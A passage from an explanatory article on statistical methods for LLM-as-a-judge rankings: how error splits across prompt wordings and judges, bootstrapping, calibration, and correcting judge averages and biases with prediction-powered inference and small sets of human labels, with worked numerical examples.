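√(s_answers² + s_wordings²/W + s_judges²/J),

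where s_answers is the random error left after all the comparisons, s_wordings and s_judges are the spreads between wordings and between judges, and W and J are how many of each the project used.

Suppose the project used five wordings and three judges. If the random error is 15 Elo points and the spread is 30 points between wordings and 50 between judges, the standard error is 35 points. Quadrupling the number of comparisons would lower it only to 33, while dividing the original number among six judges would lower it to 29. The formula leaves out any error that all the judges share.

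A bootstrap can estimate the same thing if the program resamples judges first, then wordings, then pairs of images. Three judges are too few for a reliable estimate, so the project should also publish each judge's ranking separately. If a conclusion is to apply to images outside the collection, the program should resample images too. Sarmadi and colleagues resampled their 608 sites to get the interval of 0.50 to 0.61.

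Correcting a model's stated confidence can make its probabilities more accurate, but it can't fix a wrong ranking. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, found that small language models were overconfident when comparing texts. Dividing all the log-odds by a constant brought the stated probabilities much closer to the models' actual accuracy. But if the probabilities fit a single set of scores, this divides every score by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. They suggest averaging over several models or prompts instead, but didn't test this.

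Any later analysis that uses the scores should include their uncertainty. DiGiuseppe and Flynn used their scores to predict whether people support an independent central bank. They drew many plausible sets of scores from the fitted model and repeated the analysis with each. The estimated effect was about three quarters the size of the estimate from single ratings, and its intervals were wider. For some judges, these differences determined whether the effect was statistically significant.

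### Correcting the judge with human labels

None of these methods detects an error that every judge and wording shares, so a project needs some answers from outside the models. One approach is prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as combining a small labelled sample with predictions for a large unlabelled one. In its simplest form,

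corrected estimate = judge's average on all pairs + average of (human answer − judge's answer) on the labelled pairs.

Suppose a judge compares 10,000 pairs of streets, one from each of two cities, and prefers the first city's street in 70% of them. People label a random 300 of these pairs and prefer the first city's street in 58%. The judge prefers it in 69% of the same 300, which is 11 points more than people do, so the corrected estimate for all the pairs is 70 − 11 = 59%.

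The judge's answers reduce the margin of error more when they match the human labels more often. If the two disagree on 15% of the labelled pairs, the margin is 4.3 points, compared with 5.6 for the human labels alone. If they disagree on 25%, the margin is 5.6 points, the same as without the 10,000 model comparisons. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's answers less weight when they are less informative. In the 25% case, it would give them about half weight, which would reduce the margin to 4.9 points.

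The labelled pairs must be a random sample of the pairs that the estimate covers, because a correction learned from easy pairs may not fit close ones. This is a problem for programs that choose each pair based on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends the method to pairs chosen this way for ranking language models, and its intervals remain valid even if the preference model behind the ranking is wrong.

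A few hundred labels can correct an average for a city, but not thousands of individual scores. For single images, a project can use the labels to estimate how much particular features bias the judge, much as UrbanAlign used human votes to weight its item scores. Xu and colleagues did this for GPT-4o-mini's choices between written answers. They predicted the human choice from the judge's score and the answers' differences in length and formatting. Accuracy rose from 58% to 86% on one set of pairs where the worse answer looked better, and hardly changed on ordinary pairs, going from 94% to 93%. They measured accuracy on pairs they hadn't used to fit the correction, as any project should.

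Labels can also help researchers decide whether to apply a correction. Xu and colleagues tested a rule that applied it only if the corrected ranking agreed with a few trusted labels at least as well as the original did. With ten or more labels, the rule never applied a harmful correction in 60 sets of items, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. But even with 40 labels, it applied a helpful correction only 59% of the time.

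Correcting the ranking with labels only brings it closer to whatever the labels measure. For wealth, survey data make better labels than people's opinions of the images. In earlier work by Sarmadi and colleagues, experts who estimated wealth directly from satellite images did worse than a statistical model that used features the experts had identified. Labels from those experts could have passed their errors on to the ranking, whereas survey data from perhaps 100 of the 608 sites would have provided an independent check.
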